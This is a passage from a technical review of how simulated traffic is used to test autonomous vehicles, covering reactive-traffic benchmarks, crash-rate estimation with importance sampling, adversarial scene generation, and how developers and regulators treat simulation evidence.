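In 937 scenes the AV follows roughly its recorded route but drives faster, slows down or stops, like the AV that brakes at the junction. In 900 it heads the same way but is shifted sideways, for example by changing lanes or merging at a different point. In the other 799 it goes somewhere else, for example by turning where the recorded car went straight.

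These scenes are much harder than ordinary driving. If the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, at least one collides with the AV in 83 percent of scenes, and the time to collision falls below half a second in 98 percent. A collision rate from this test is therefore a poor indicator of how often simulated drivers would hit an AV in everyday traffic.

The main measure is the number of vehicles per scene that hit the AV and are at fault. A vehicle is at fault if its front hits the AV, if the AV has stopped, or if the vehicle has already left the road. It is not at fault if it has stopped or if the AV hits it from behind. A second measure counts close calls, in which a vehicle approaches the AV from behind with a time to collision below half a second. For a driver closing in at 5 m/s, that is a gap of less than 2.5 metres. Further measures cover collisions between the other road users,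 leaving the road, driving the wrong way, and unrealistic steering or acceleration.

### Far more collisions when the AV is outside the model's control

The researchers trained six traffic models on about 640,000 other nuPlan scenes. SMART, CAT-K, TrajTok and VBD also appear in Waymo's benchmark. MTR is a forecasting model that many of the 2023 entrants built on, and CTG is an early diffusion model. Each model updated twice a second. The first column of figures shows collisions with the AV when the model also controlled the AV, and the other columns show results when the AV followed its new path.

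| Traffic | Collisions per scene, model drives AV | Collisions per scene, AV on new path | Close calls per scene | Steps with acceleration above 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | 0.9829 | 1.5380 | 0.16% |
| CTG | 0.2527 | 0.6195 | 0.9476 | 10.87% |
| VBD | 0.0819 | 0.2276 | 0.4711 | 0.01% |
| MTR | 0.0781 | 0.1457 | 0.5819 | 0.64% |
| CAT-K | 0.0095 | 0.1426 | 0.4029 | 10.25% |
| SMART | 0.0125 | 0.1419 | 0.3976 | 9.74% |
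| TrajTok | 0.0099 | 0.1407 | 0.4173 | 3.23% |

All six models react to the AV to some extent, since log replay produces about seven times as many collisions as SMART. But collisions are 11 times as frequent with SMART as when SMART also drove the AV, and 14 times as frequent with TrajTok. In one scene where the AV turned in a different direction from the recording, a car simulated by VBD stayed near its recorded path and hit the AV, while SMART's car avoided it.

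Better realism did not reliably bring better reactions. CAT-K matched the recordings more closely than SMART, both in paths and in speeds and accelerations, but had 376 collisions with the AV in the whole test, against SMART's 374. TrajTok had 371 and MTR 384, so the order of these four could easily be chance. The difference between MTR and CTG is clearer, as MTR was less realistic on the same two measures but had less than a quarter as many collisions. Realism and reaction are still somewhat related, since the three models that matched the recordings best also had the fewest collisions.

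SMART and CAT-K may avoid some collisions with the AV by making vehicles brake harder than a person would. Their vehicles speed up or brake at more than 6 m/s² at around a tenth of all steps (last column), which recorded vehicles hardly ever do. The benchmark can't confirm that avoiding the AV is the cause, because it doesn't separate the vehicles that are reacting from the rest, and models that choose from a fixed list of movements may produce jerky driving everywhere.

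The first two columns also differ in two ways at once. In the second, the model no longer controls the AV, and the AV follows paths that the researchers selected to cause trouble. A model driving the AV itself would rarely choose those paths.

### Giving the AV its recorded path

An earlier study, *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025), ran traffic models twice on 4,393 WOMD validation scenes, changing only what controlled the AV. In the first run, the model controlled all road users, including the AV. In the second, known as partial replay, the AV repeated its recorded path and the model controlled everyone else. The recording shows how people responded to that path, so a good traffic model should do about as well in the second run as in the first.

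In one recorded scene, the AV stopped at a junction when the light turned yellow. TrafficBots instead simulated the AV driving through without slowing, with a car following it. In a second run, the AV repeated its recorded stop, but the car behind carried on as it had in the first run and hit it.

To find such scenes automatically, Schofield and colleagues calculated the change in the realism score for each scene $i$:

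$$\Delta_i = M_i - \hat M_i$$

Here $M_i$ is the score when the model moves every road user, and $\hat M_i$ is the score when the AV replays its recorded path. They calculated this once for all scored road users and once without the AV, whose exact match to the recording raises $\hat M_i$. If either figure exceeded 0.05, they counted the traffic as confused.

By this measure, TrafficBots was confused in 16.7 percent of scenes and GUMP in 35.6 percent, although GUMP had the higher realism score (0.702 against 0.662). SMART had a realism score of 0.746 and was confused in 0.6 percent of scenes.

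Schofield and colleagues attribute the difference to training. TrafficBots and GUMP were trained by simulating whole scenes in which they controlled every road user, including the AV, so they could come to depend on the AV moving as they predicted. SMART was trained on recorded pasts, in which it controlled no road users. To test a remedy, the researchers retrained TrafficBots, giving each road user a 10 percent chance of following its recorded path. This "control dropout" reduced the share of confused scenes from 16.7 to 7.2 percent and lowered the realism score only from 0.662 to 0.655.

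SMART's results barely changed when it lost control of the AV in partial replay, but in *ReactSim-Bench* its simulated road users hit the AV 11 times as often. SMART can probably handle an AV it doesn't control as long as the AV drives much as it did in the recording, and has trouble only when the AV does something unusual. This is not certain, because the studies used different datasets and measures. Rerunning the *ReactSim-Bench* scenes with the AV on its recorded path would show how much of the increase comes from SMART losing control of the AV and how much from the AV's unusual driving.

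### Finding the road users who matter

WOSAC scores only a few road users, and these may not include the ones interacting with the AV. Schofield and colleagues therefore used an existing set of WOMD labels to add "causal agents", road users whose presence directly affects what the AV does. With the causal agents included, TrafficBots was confused in 24.8 percent of scenes, up from 16.7 percent. When the AV replayed its path, the causal agents' own realism score changed by 0.042 on average, compared with 0.025 for the road users that WOSAC scores.

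The label, however, identifies road users who influence the AV, while testing reactions requires those whom the AV influences. Schofield and colleagues argue that influence is usually mutual, which is plausible for two cars meeting at a merge. But the driver behind the AV may have almost no effect on it and still be the first to hit it when it brakes.

*CaFe* (Tung, Phoolari and colleagues, November 2026), a paper on generating traffic that follows written instructions, describes a method for identifying what recorded vehicles react to. Whenever a vehicle slows, waits or changes lanes, the method simulates a "ghost" of it that continues along its path as if it had not reacted. The method treats the first road user the ghost hits as the cause, provided that road user reached the collision point before the vehicle did in the recording. If the ghost reaches a red light before hitting anyone,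 the method treats the light as the cause. It finds about ten such reactions per scene.

### Why frequent updates help here

Frequent updates tend to lower a model's WOSAC score, but in *ReactSim-Bench* models generally did better when they updated more than once a second. The traffic model has no information about what the tested car will do next, so it can respond to the car's movements only at its next update.

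Errors still build up, so the most frequent updates weren't best for every model. But choosing the update rate by WOSAC score could produce traffic that reacts too slowly to a real AV.

The order of moves within a single step can also matter. *Trajeglish* (2023) presents an early next-token traffic model and tests it in scenes where most road users repeat their recorded movements. The road user controlled by the model collided much less often when the model chose its movement last, using the others' movements in that step as input. The published procedure for *ReactSim-Bench* gives the traffic a similar advantage, since the AV moves first and the others receive its new position before they move. With steps of a tenth of a second, the effect is probably small.

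### Reacting too early

A simulated driver can also avoid a collision by using information that no real driver would have. Tung and colleagues studied simulators in which a developer can instruct one car to cut in late ahead of another. In some of them, the model of the second car also receives the instruction or the first car's planned path. The second car then slows down before the first starts to cut in, so the dangerous situation the developer wanted to test never occurs.

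To detect whether a hidden instruction to one car affects how the other drivers behave, the test simulates a scene with the instruction and then again without it, using the same random numbers. In the second run, the instructed car repeats its movements from the first. The other drivers can therefore observe the same things about that car in both runs, so any difference in how they drive must come from the instruction.

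After eight seconds, 82.7 percent of nearby moving road users had shifted by more than half a metre when every road user's model received all the instructions. The share was 26.7 percent when each model received only its own road user's instruction but could use the others' planned paths. It was zero in CaFe, the researchers' own model, in which each road user works from predictions based only on what the others have visibly done.

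The realism score didn't penalise the use of hidden information. The version that shared all instructions scored 0.7651, slightly more than CaFe's 0.7631. But in AV testing, outside software doesn't give the traffic model its plans, so a simulator whose road users coordinate by sharing plans would lose part of that coordination as soon as a developer connected a real AV.

Tung and colleagues also checked whether the second driver still reacted, which they defined as slowing by at least 0.5 m/s within three seconds of the recorded driver's reaction. CaFe's drivers did so in 81.7 percent of runs and hit the first car in 5.8 percent. Drivers whose model used only past movements, without predicting what others would do next, reacted almost as often (79.5 percent) but collided more often (9.8 percent). Predicting what others will do evidently helps, even when the prediction relies only on visible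 behaviour.

### Avoiding a collision and reacting like a person

Nobody recorded how people would respond to the AV paths in *ReactSim-Bench*, so its metrics reward safe responses rather than human-like ones. A simulated driver who brakes the instant the AV does scores better than one who takes a second to notice, as people do. If some real drivers would have hit the AV, a perfectly human-like model would sometimes hit it too, but the benchmark can't show how many collisions a realistic model should have.

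The AV paths also limit what can be concluded from the collision counts. The paths come from a planner trained on human driving and may not resemble the mistakes of a particular company's software. Because they are fixed, the AV drives on even if the other driver fails to give way, whereas real AV software might brake or swerve. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues used planners that could respond, and found a much smaller rise in collisions when the traffic model lost control of the AV. AutoWorld's collision rate was 8.1 percent when it controlled every road user, including the AV. When a learned planner drove the AV, the rate was 13.1 percent for collisions with the AV and 11.3 percent for collisions among the other road users. These planners were also driving normally rather than following paths selected to cause conflicts.

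Tests of how simulated road users react to the AV largely leave out pedestrians and cyclists. *ReactSim-Bench* counts only vehicles that hit the AV, and in Li and colleagues' reactive traffic, pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements. Neither tests whether a simulated pedestrian would step back from an AV that fails to stop.

Two other benchmarks replace the missing human responses with a fixed rule or with people's judgments. *CausalDrive* (2026), which presents a model that generates driving video, includes a test in which the AV forces its way in front of other cars. The test counts slowing down as the correct response, although real drivers sometimes close the gap instead. Simulated drivers set to be polite slowed down in 82 percent of cases. For *ReactDrive* (2026), another video model, people judged how the traffic reacted to changed AV paths. People can spot a car that behaves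 absurdly, but they can't tell from a video whether 5 or 20 percent of drivers would have failed to brake.

How the simulated drivers behave can change how safe the AV appears. *Apollo World* (2026) has an adjustable setting for how aggressive its simulated drivers are. In scenes with dense traffic, the AV collided in 2.1 percent of cases when the simulated drivers were most cautious, 3.8 percent at the default setting, and 15.6 percent when they were most aggressive. Without data on how people respond, a developer can't tell which of these figures to believe.

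### Data that could settle it

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, points out that recordings of ordinary driving don't uniquely determine how people would respond to different AV behaviour. Collecting more of them would therefore not be enough to model those responses. For example, a model that learned to brake for red lights and one that learned to brake for the car in front could both fit the recordings, but they would behave very differently when the AV brakes for no visible reason.

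Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, separate two questions that are easy to confuse:

$$p\left(Y\mid H,\operatorname{do}(a')\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p\left(Y_{a'}\mid H,F^+\right)$$

Here $H$ is what happened up to the moment of the change, $a'$ is the AV's new action, $Y$ is what follows, and $F^+$ is what the recording shows after that moment. The first expression describes what would follow in situations like this one if the AV braked. The second describes what would have followed in this particular case, given everything the recording later shows, such as the driver behind responding slowly to something else. No recording can show this second outcome, because each event happens only once. The researchers therefore used the CARLA driving simulator, which has simulated rather than human drivers but let them rerun the same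 scene with a different AV action.

Investigating a particular crash may require answering the second question, but a developer building traffic to test an AV needs to answer only the first, which experiments can do. In *CommonRoad-Game* (2026), a person uses a keyboard to drive a simulated car among AVs. In the published demonstration, the person deliberately cuts in and stops to test how the AV responds. Researchers could instead test how people respond, by having the AV follow the paths from *ReactSim-Bench* while ordinary drivers use a steering wheel and pedals to drive the car behind. With enough drivers per scene, researchers would learn how long people take to respond, how hard they brake and how often they crash.

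They could then compare simulated drivers with these people using measures like those in *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). These are the TTC and relative speed when a driver begins to adjust speed, the same two values when the adjustment ends, and the adjustment's duration. In recordings from one junction where drivers' views were partly blocked, SMART matched people worst on duration, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.526, compared with 0.136 to 0.199 for the other four measures. The comparison may be unfair to SMART, which had only a placeholder for the map, but it shows that a model can come fairly close on TTC and relative speed while getting the duration of a reaction wrong.

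People may drive differently in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt, so researchers would also need some data from real roads. An AV company could vary harmless behaviour at random, for example by sometimes waiting half a second longer at a green light, and record how the drivers behind respond. Because chance would decide when the AV waits, their responses could not be explained by a pedestrian or traffic light that influenced both them and the AV. Sudden stops and forced merges would be too dangerous to test this way, so most of the evidence about them would have to come from driving simulators and test tracks.

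## From realistic traffic to an estimate of crash risk

To judge whether an AV is safe enough, a developer needs to estimate how often it would crash, usually in crashes per million miles. The realism score can't provide this estimate, because it measures the traffic rather than the AV and hardly changes with the rare behaviour that causes most crashes. Some researchers have therefore built traffic models and tests for rare events and fitted them to crash records as well as to recordings of ordinary driving.

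### The crash rate as an average

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, write the probability of a crash as an average over everything that could happen on a drive:

$$P(A)=\sum_x P(x)\,P(A\mid x),\qquad P(x)=P(s_0)\prod_{k=0}^{T}P(u_k\mid s_k)$$

Here $A$ is the event that the AV crashes, and $x$ is one possible drive. A drive consists of a starting scene $s_0$ and the movements $u_k$ that the other road users make at each step $k$, given the situation $s_k$. $P(x)$ is the probability of that drive in real traffic, and $P(A\mid x)$ is the probability that the AV crashes in it. Dividing $P(A)$ by the average length of a drive gives crashes per mile.

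A realistic traffic model supplies only the behaviour, $P(u_k\mid s_k)$. An estimate of crash risk also needs the frequency of the starting scenes and $P(A\mid x)$. WOMD can't supply the frequency, because Waymo selected the scenes for interaction at rates it hasn't published. $P(A\mid x)$ depends on the AV's software.

Most terms in the sum are close to zero, so a few rare ones make up most of the total. Suppose an AV brakes a million times with a car behind it. In 999,000 cases the driver behind is attentive and has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the AV. In the other 1,000 the driver is looking at a phone and has a one-in-a-hundred chance. On average, the attentive drivers cause about one crash and the distracted drivers cause ten, so 0.1 percent of the drivers cause about 91 percent of the crashes.

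### How many crashes 574 hours should contain

WOMD holds 574 hours of recordings. That much ordinary driving would include hardly any crashes. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives totals of 3,294 billion vehicle miles and 6.18 million police-reported crashes for that year. According to the US National Safety Council (NSC), those crashes involved about 10.9 million vehicles, or 3.3 per million vehicle miles. NSC's own estimate, which includes unreported crashes, is 23.3 million vehicles, or 7.1 per million vehicle miles.

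Neither source gives an average speed. At 10 m/s, the speed in the earlier examples, 574 hours come to about 12,800 miles. The expected number of crashes involving the recording car is then

$$12{,}800\times\frac{3.3}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx0.04$$

or 0.09 with unreported crashes. It would take more than 20 datasets of this size to expect one police-reported crash. The recordings also include other vehicles, but if they followed ten moving vehicles the whole way, the expected total would still be only about a quarter of a police-reported crash.

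The national figures include freeways, and city streets are more dangerous. On the streets where its driverless cars operate, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, after correcting for unreported ones. At that rate, 574 hours of driving would still include only 0.05 injury crashes. WOMD may contain more because its scenes were selected for interactions, but a model can't learn the frequency of crashes from so few examples, especially among thousands of false collision labels.

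Near misses are more common than crashes. The 100-Car study recorded about 2 million miles of driving over a year in 100 instrumented cars, according to *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026). *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020) lists 82 crashes, 761 near crashes and 8,295 less serious incidents from that study. At the same rates, 574 hours would contain about half a crash, five near crashes and 53 less serious incidents. The study's crash rate is about 12 times the police-reported rate, so its 82 crashes probably include many minor contacts.

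The benchmark's simulations are also too short in total. The 44,920 test scenes, simulated 32 times for eight seconds each, add up to about 71,000 miles at 10 m/s. In perfectly realistic traffic, an AV that drove like an average person would be in about 0.24 police-reported crashes over that distance. An entrant could therefore simulate the whole test set with no real crashes even if its crash rate were several times too high or too low.

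### One collision every 13.5 minutes

Sim agents collide far more often than this. In *ReactSim-Bench*, when the TrajTok model drove the AV as well as the traffic, other vehicles caused 0.0099 collisions with the AV per eight-second scene. That is one every

$$\frac{8\ \text{seconds}}{0.0099}\approx808\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 13.5 minutes. At 10 m/s, a human driver is in a police-reported crash about once every 13,500 hours, a year and a half of driving day and night. The simulated rate is about 60,000 times as high, or 28,000 times if the human rate includes unreported crashes. It also leaves out any collisions that the AV itself caused.

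The comparison is biased against the model because the researchers chose scenes with potential conflicts, but that can't easily explain a factor of 60,000. If the model never collided in any other situation, its overall rate would match the human one only if such scenes made up one in 60,000 eight-second stretches of driving, or one every 133 hours. City traffic probably produces potential conflicts much more often.

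A developer therefore can't use the raw collision count as an estimate of crash risk. Dividing every result by 60,000 wouldn't fix this, because the excess collisions come from errors in the model and may not involve the same situations as real crashes. An AV that handled the model's errors well could still do badly with distracted people.

### How a small error can reverse a ranking

Suppose a developer is choosing between two releases of its software. Release A is the AV in the example above, which distracted drivers hit fairly often when it brakes. Release B brakes more smoothly, so only one in a thousand distracted drivers hits it, but it sometimes slows at an awkward moment and collides with four in a million attentive drivers. The developer's simulator is right about everything except the share of distracted drivers, which it sets at one in 10,000 when the true share is one in 1,000.

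| Crashes per million occasions | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic, attentive drivers | 1 | 4 |
| Real traffic, distracted drivers | 10 | 1 |
| **Real traffic, total** | **11** | **5** |
| Simulation, attentive drivers | 1 | 4 |
| Simulation, distracted drivers | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Simulation, total** | **2** | **4.1** |

Release A crashes more than twice as often as release B on the road but appears safer in the simulation, so a developer relying on the simulation would choose release A.

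The error would hardly change the realism score. It affects nine drivers in 10,000, so in 97 percent of scenes none of the 32 rollouts would differ for the driver behind the AV. The score would rise slightly in scenes where the recorded driver was attentive, because fewer rollouts would show a distracted one. It would fall in the one scene in a thousand where the recorded driver was distracted. These changes would partly cancel out, and neither could move the average by more than about 0.001, which is the gap between the top three models on the leaderboard.

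Training can cause errors like this. Hu and colleagues point out that dangerous interactions take up a small part of most trajectories, so a model can be accurate overall and still get them wrong. They use a reward based on a few interaction measures, such as the TTC when a driver starts to slow, and on how common each value is in the INTERACTION recordings. This brought all five distributions closer to the recorded ones than SMART's were. However, the reward is highest for the most common value. Without the other parts of the training, which preserve some variety, a model could maximize the reward by always reacting in the most typical way, and the unusual reactions that cause crashes would disappear.

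### Fitting traffic to crash records

NeuralNDE, which Yan, Zou and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2023, treats crashes separately from ordinary driving. A neural network learns normal movements from recordings, including some from a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. If the network's proposed next movements would cause a collision, a second component, the conflict critic, either allows the collision or passes the movements to a third component, which replaces them with safe ones.

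This lets researchers control the crash rate directly. If the first network proposes one crash every 100 miles and people have one every 300,000, the critic should accept one proposed crash in 3,000. The researchers fit the accepted crashes to real statistics on frequency, type and severity, and compare near misses as well. Models like SMART have no such adjustment, and their collisions result from whatever errors remain after training.

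Liu and colleagues instead give each simulated crash a human cause. At each time step, a simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Depending on the situation, this can produce a dangerous cut-in, a car running a red light or a conflict at a roundabout. The underlying study of crash causes attributes 41 percent of crashes to recognition failures, 33 percent to bad decisions, 11 percent to poor execution and 7 percent to sleep.

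The researchers then adjust how often each error occurs until the mixture of crash types matches police records. If $A_{k,i}$ is the contribution of error $i$ to crashes of type $k$, and $I_i$ is the factor by which they multiply that error's probability, the predicted frequency of that crash type is

$$\hat R_k=\sum_i A_{k,i}\,I_i$$

Suppose the simulation has 80 rear-end crashes per 100 million miles, 60 from recognition failures and 20 from bad decisions, while the real number is 110. Increasing recognition failures by half would close the gap, since 60 × 1.5 + 20 = 110, but it would also change the number of side collisions. A program therefore chooses a factor for each type of error to bring all crash types as close as possible to the records. It limits each factor to between 0.5 and 2 per round. The researchers then run the simulation again, because crashes don't rise exactly in proportion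 to errors.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* that their simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data for 2016 to 2021. They take this as confirmation that the traffic is realistic, but the evidence is weak because they had tuned the drivers' errors to reproduce crash statistics. The real rate is also for Michigan, while the simulation covers only Mcity, a test site with three roundabouts and six signalised intersections, so a faithful simulation could well have had a different rate.

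More importantly, different driver errors can produce the same number of crashes among human drivers but different numbers around an AV. A given rate of rear-end crashes could come from frequent one-second lapses in attention or from rarer five-second ones. If an AV brakes suddenly more often than people do, the short lapses might cause many more crashes than the records suggest. We can't tell from the records which pattern is correct, because they cover crashes in which people were following other human drivers. Experiments on how drivers react to AVs could help to distinguish the two.

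### Importance sampling

Even with perfectly realistic traffic, it takes many miles to measure a crash rate near the human one. A standard error of 10 percent requires about 100 crashes, or about 30 million miles for police-reported crashes. For deaths, which occur at a rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles in the NHTSA data, it requires more than 8 billion miles.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and then correcting for it. The tester draws each drive $x$ from a distribution $q$ that contains more danger than the natural distribution $P$, and gives every result a weight:

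$$P(A)\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}W(x_i)\,P(A\mid x_i),\qquad W(x)=\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}=\prod_{k=0}^{T}\frac{P(u_k\mid s_k)}{q(u_k\mid s_k)}$$

Take release A again, with one distracted driver in 1,000. The tester makes half of the drivers distracted instead. In 1,000 runs, about 500 have a distracted driver, and one in a hundred of these, or five, end in a crash. Each of the five has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash probability is

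$$\frac{5\times0.002}{1{,}000}=0.00001$$

This is ten crashes per million occasions, the correct rate for distracted drivers. Without importance sampling, the tester would have needed about 500,000 runs to see five such crashes.

The estimate leaves out the one crash per million caused by attentive drivers, because such a crash almost never appears in 1,000 runs. If one did appear, its weight would be 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and it alone would raise the estimate to roughly 180 times the true value. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but a short test can be far off if the tester has made the wrong behaviour more common.

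Long drives add another difficulty, because a run's weight is a product over all its steps. If a tester changed the behaviour of 50 vehicles at every step, the weights would soon differ by many orders of magnitude, and a handful of runs would determine the result. Liu and colleagues therefore change only one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. For each vehicle, they multiply the natural probability of each possible movement by the estimated probability that the movement leads to a crash with the AV, then add up the products. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger, while the others drive naturally.

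To estimate the probability of a crash, they use a model of a human driver in place of the AV, since an outside tester doesn't know how the AV will respond. The AV may fail in situations that a human would handle easily, so the challenger also has to make some movements that look harmless. The text of Part I describes a weighted average of natural and dangerous movements, which would include these. The printed formula must be incomplete, because it has only the dangerous part, multiplied by 3,000, so its probabilities would add up to 3,000 instead of one. If testers left out the natural part, the AV would never face movements that are safe according to the human model, and the estimated crash rate would be too low.

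Importance sampling also requires a model that can calculate the probability of each movement. A next-token model does this at every step. A diffusion model is harder to use because it doesn't directly provide these probabilities.

Liu and colleagues describe their estimate as unbiased, which is true with respect to their simulated traffic because the weights use the model's $P$ rather than the real one. If the model has a tenth of the real number of distracted drivers, each crash they cause gets a tenth of the weight it should have. Extra runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct this error.

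### Dense reinforcement learning

A challenger that looks only one step ahead can miss dangers that take several steps to develop. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues instead trained challengers by reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because nearly all the training data is irrelevant. A ten-minute drive has 6,000 steps of a tenth of a second, of which perhaps 20 affect whether a crash happens. The rest add random variation to what the challenger learns, which hides the effect of those 20.

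Feng and colleagues' method, dense reinforcement learning, removes the uncritical steps from the training data and joins the critical ones. In the example, the challenger would learn from 20 connected steps. The challenger learns when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, and with what probability, so that the weighted estimate converges quickly.

They tested a real car on highway and urban test tracks, with virtual vehicles around it, and reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, measured in test miles, than testing in natural traffic. As with any importance sampling, the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the natural traffic model used to compute the weights.

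### A crash rate for Autoware

Liu and colleagues combine these techniques into a behavioural safety assessment that an outside organisation could run without access to an AV's code. They tried it on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system.

The first part resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. The cases for that skill are based on 11,701 cut-ins from the Argoverse 2 dataset. How hard the AV would have to brake was calculated for each combination of distance and relative speed, then compared with how hard people brake. Trivial or impossible cases were discarded, and hard ones were sampled more densely. The AV drives each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

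Autoware passed six of the 14. It never hit a car that cut in, but it collided in 79 percent of runs in which a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk. The researchers chose the cases for difficulty, not in proportion to how often they occur, so these percentages aren't crash rates.

The second part does estimate a crash rate. In 936 hours of computing, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity among naturalistic traffic with importance sampling. The weighted result was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also exposed specific faults. At one roundabout, a car that edged in at a particular position made Autoware replan its route and get stuck. Autoware's developers have since fixed this bug.

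Autoware's result is so bad that the exact realism of the traffic hardly matters. Even if the model had made every dangerous behaviour ten times too common, Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often as people. Realism would matter a great deal for an AV close to human performance. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles through June 2026, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human rate is less than six times Waymo's, so a tenfold error in the frequency of dangerous behaviour could make an AV as safe as Waymo's look worse than a human driver.

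Autoware's result also leaves out perception failures, since the researchers gave the software the true positions of all road users. They acknowledge that simulating human behaviour accurately over long periods is still unsolved.

### Scenes designed to cause a collision

Many researchers look only for failures, without estimating how often they occur. In adversarial scene generation, a program steers one or more road users so that the AV crashes or nearly crashes. *RiskFlow* (2026) selects two to ten road users with a short time to collision in scenes from the nuScenes dataset and changes their movements. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) learns from about 20,000 clips of 20 seconds from a private dataset. Half of the clips show simulated dangerous situations. Only about 500 show real dangerous situations, and the researchers repeat these in training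 to give them more influence.

A developer can learn a lot from such scenes, but not how often the AV will crash. *CCFM* (2026) defines its collision rate as the share of simulations in which the adversary and the AV collide, and counts a higher rate as a success for the generator. *CrashDojo* (2026), which bases its scenes on real accidents, likewise reports shares of completed rollouts. If an AV crashes in 30 percent of adversarial scenes, its crash rate on the road could be one per thousand miles or one per billion, depending on how often people drive like the adversary.

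The same applies to scenes that people design by hand. For *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions for language models that control unusual road users in more than 230 nuPlan scenes. Eight planners scored between 0.30 and 0.77 for safety on the part of the test that focuses on collisions. The planner that scored 0.77 probably handles strange situations better than the one that scored 0.30. But the test doesn't account for how often each type of scene occurs in real traffic, so a planner that fails in one common type could have a higher crash rate than one that fails in five very rare types.

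Researchers could estimate a crash rate from adversarial scenes by applying importance-sampling weights, provided that they know the probability of the adversary's behaviour in natural traffic. Most generators push movements towards a collision without tracking this probability. If the behaviour has zero probability under the natural model, the weight is zero and the crash adds nothing to the estimate. The generator must also be able to produce every type of natural crash, or the estimate will be too low.

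*How corner is a corner case?* (2026) takes a step in this direction for highway traffic. The user specifies a percentile of danger instead of a fixed level, and the model generates a future at that percentile of the estimated natural distribution, given what has happened so far. For example, a developer could ask for a cut-in more dangerous than 99 percent of those that would follow from the same situation. The percentile shows how rare the future is given the starting situation, but the developer would have to estimate separately how rare that situation is. The extreme percentiles are also the hardest to estimate, because few recorded drivers behaved that dangerously.

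*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tries to make simulated crashes more realistic. Its system, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that began in a similar situation and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. This should reduce the number of attacks that are too unrealistic for an AV to need to handle, but a collection of crashes doesn't show how often drivers in the same situation avoided crashing.

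### Near misses and severity

Near crashes might provide an estimate with less data, since the 100-Car study recorded about nine of them for every crash. But counting them isn't enough, because the ratio may differ for an AV. An AV that keeps small gaps but reacts instantly could have many near crashes and few crashes.

One way to estimate crash risk from near misses is extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from the extremes in a dataset to events beyond them. Suppose that per million miles, the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds 1,000 times, below 1 second 100 times and below 0.5 seconds 10 times. Each time the threshold drops by half a second, the count falls by a factor of ten, so the trend suggests one crash per million miles, where the time to collision reaches zero. Anis and colleagues applied a more sophisticated version of this method to perception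 data from autonomous vehicles on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes.

The estimate assumes that the trend continues where there is no data. If the last half-second reduced the number by a factor of 50 instead of ten, there would be one crash per 5 million miles. The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for two drivers who misjudge a gap, but less so for a driver who doesn't look up from a phone and never brakes. In simulation, the near misses would also have to be realistic, but most traffic models learn from data in which near misses are rare.

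*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) uses near misses to compare trajectories that all end without a collision. Its measure, FutureRisk, estimates how soon a dangerous event could have occurred and compares this with the safety margin the situation requires. An AV that passes a cyclist with plenty of room scores better than one that barely misses. Such a measure can help a developer choose between two releases that haven't crashed in a test, but it would have to be checked against real crashes before anyone could interpret it as a crash probability.

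Crashes also differ in severity, which a yes-or-no count ignores. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* measures the change in a vehicle's velocity at impact, one of the best predictors of injury. The researchers assume that vehicles bounce apart at a tenth of their closing speed. For two cars of equal weight, each car's velocity changes by 55 percent of the closing speed. A car moving at 10 m/s that hits an AV moving at 5 m/s from behind would change the AV's velocity by 2.75 m/s, or about 6 mph.

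To estimate harm instead of crashes, a developer can replace $P(A\mid x)$ in the formula with the expected injury in each drive. This can change the ranking of two AVs again, since many crashes are trivial. In 41 percent of the crashes that Waymo reports for its driverless cars, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's velocity changed by less than 1 mph. Serious crashes are the hardest to estimate because they are so rare. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so we would expect about 0.003 such crashes in 574 hours of driving on the same streets.

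## How developers and regulators treat simulation as safety evidence

Developers and regulators treat simulation as one kind of safety evidence among several. Waymo also counts crashes on the road and tests how its software responds when another road user suddenly creates danger. EU authorities accept virtual tests only if the manufacturer can show that its simulator is credible, and a UN forum adopted rules with a similar requirement in June 2026. The EU procedure sets no minimum accuracy for simulated traffic, so each manufacturer has to choose one and justify it.

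### What Waymo says about its simulator

Waymo uses closed-loop simulation to train and test its software, and to find rare problems before they occur on the road. An AI system called the Critic looks for bad driving on the road and in simulation so engineers can focus on the hardest cases.

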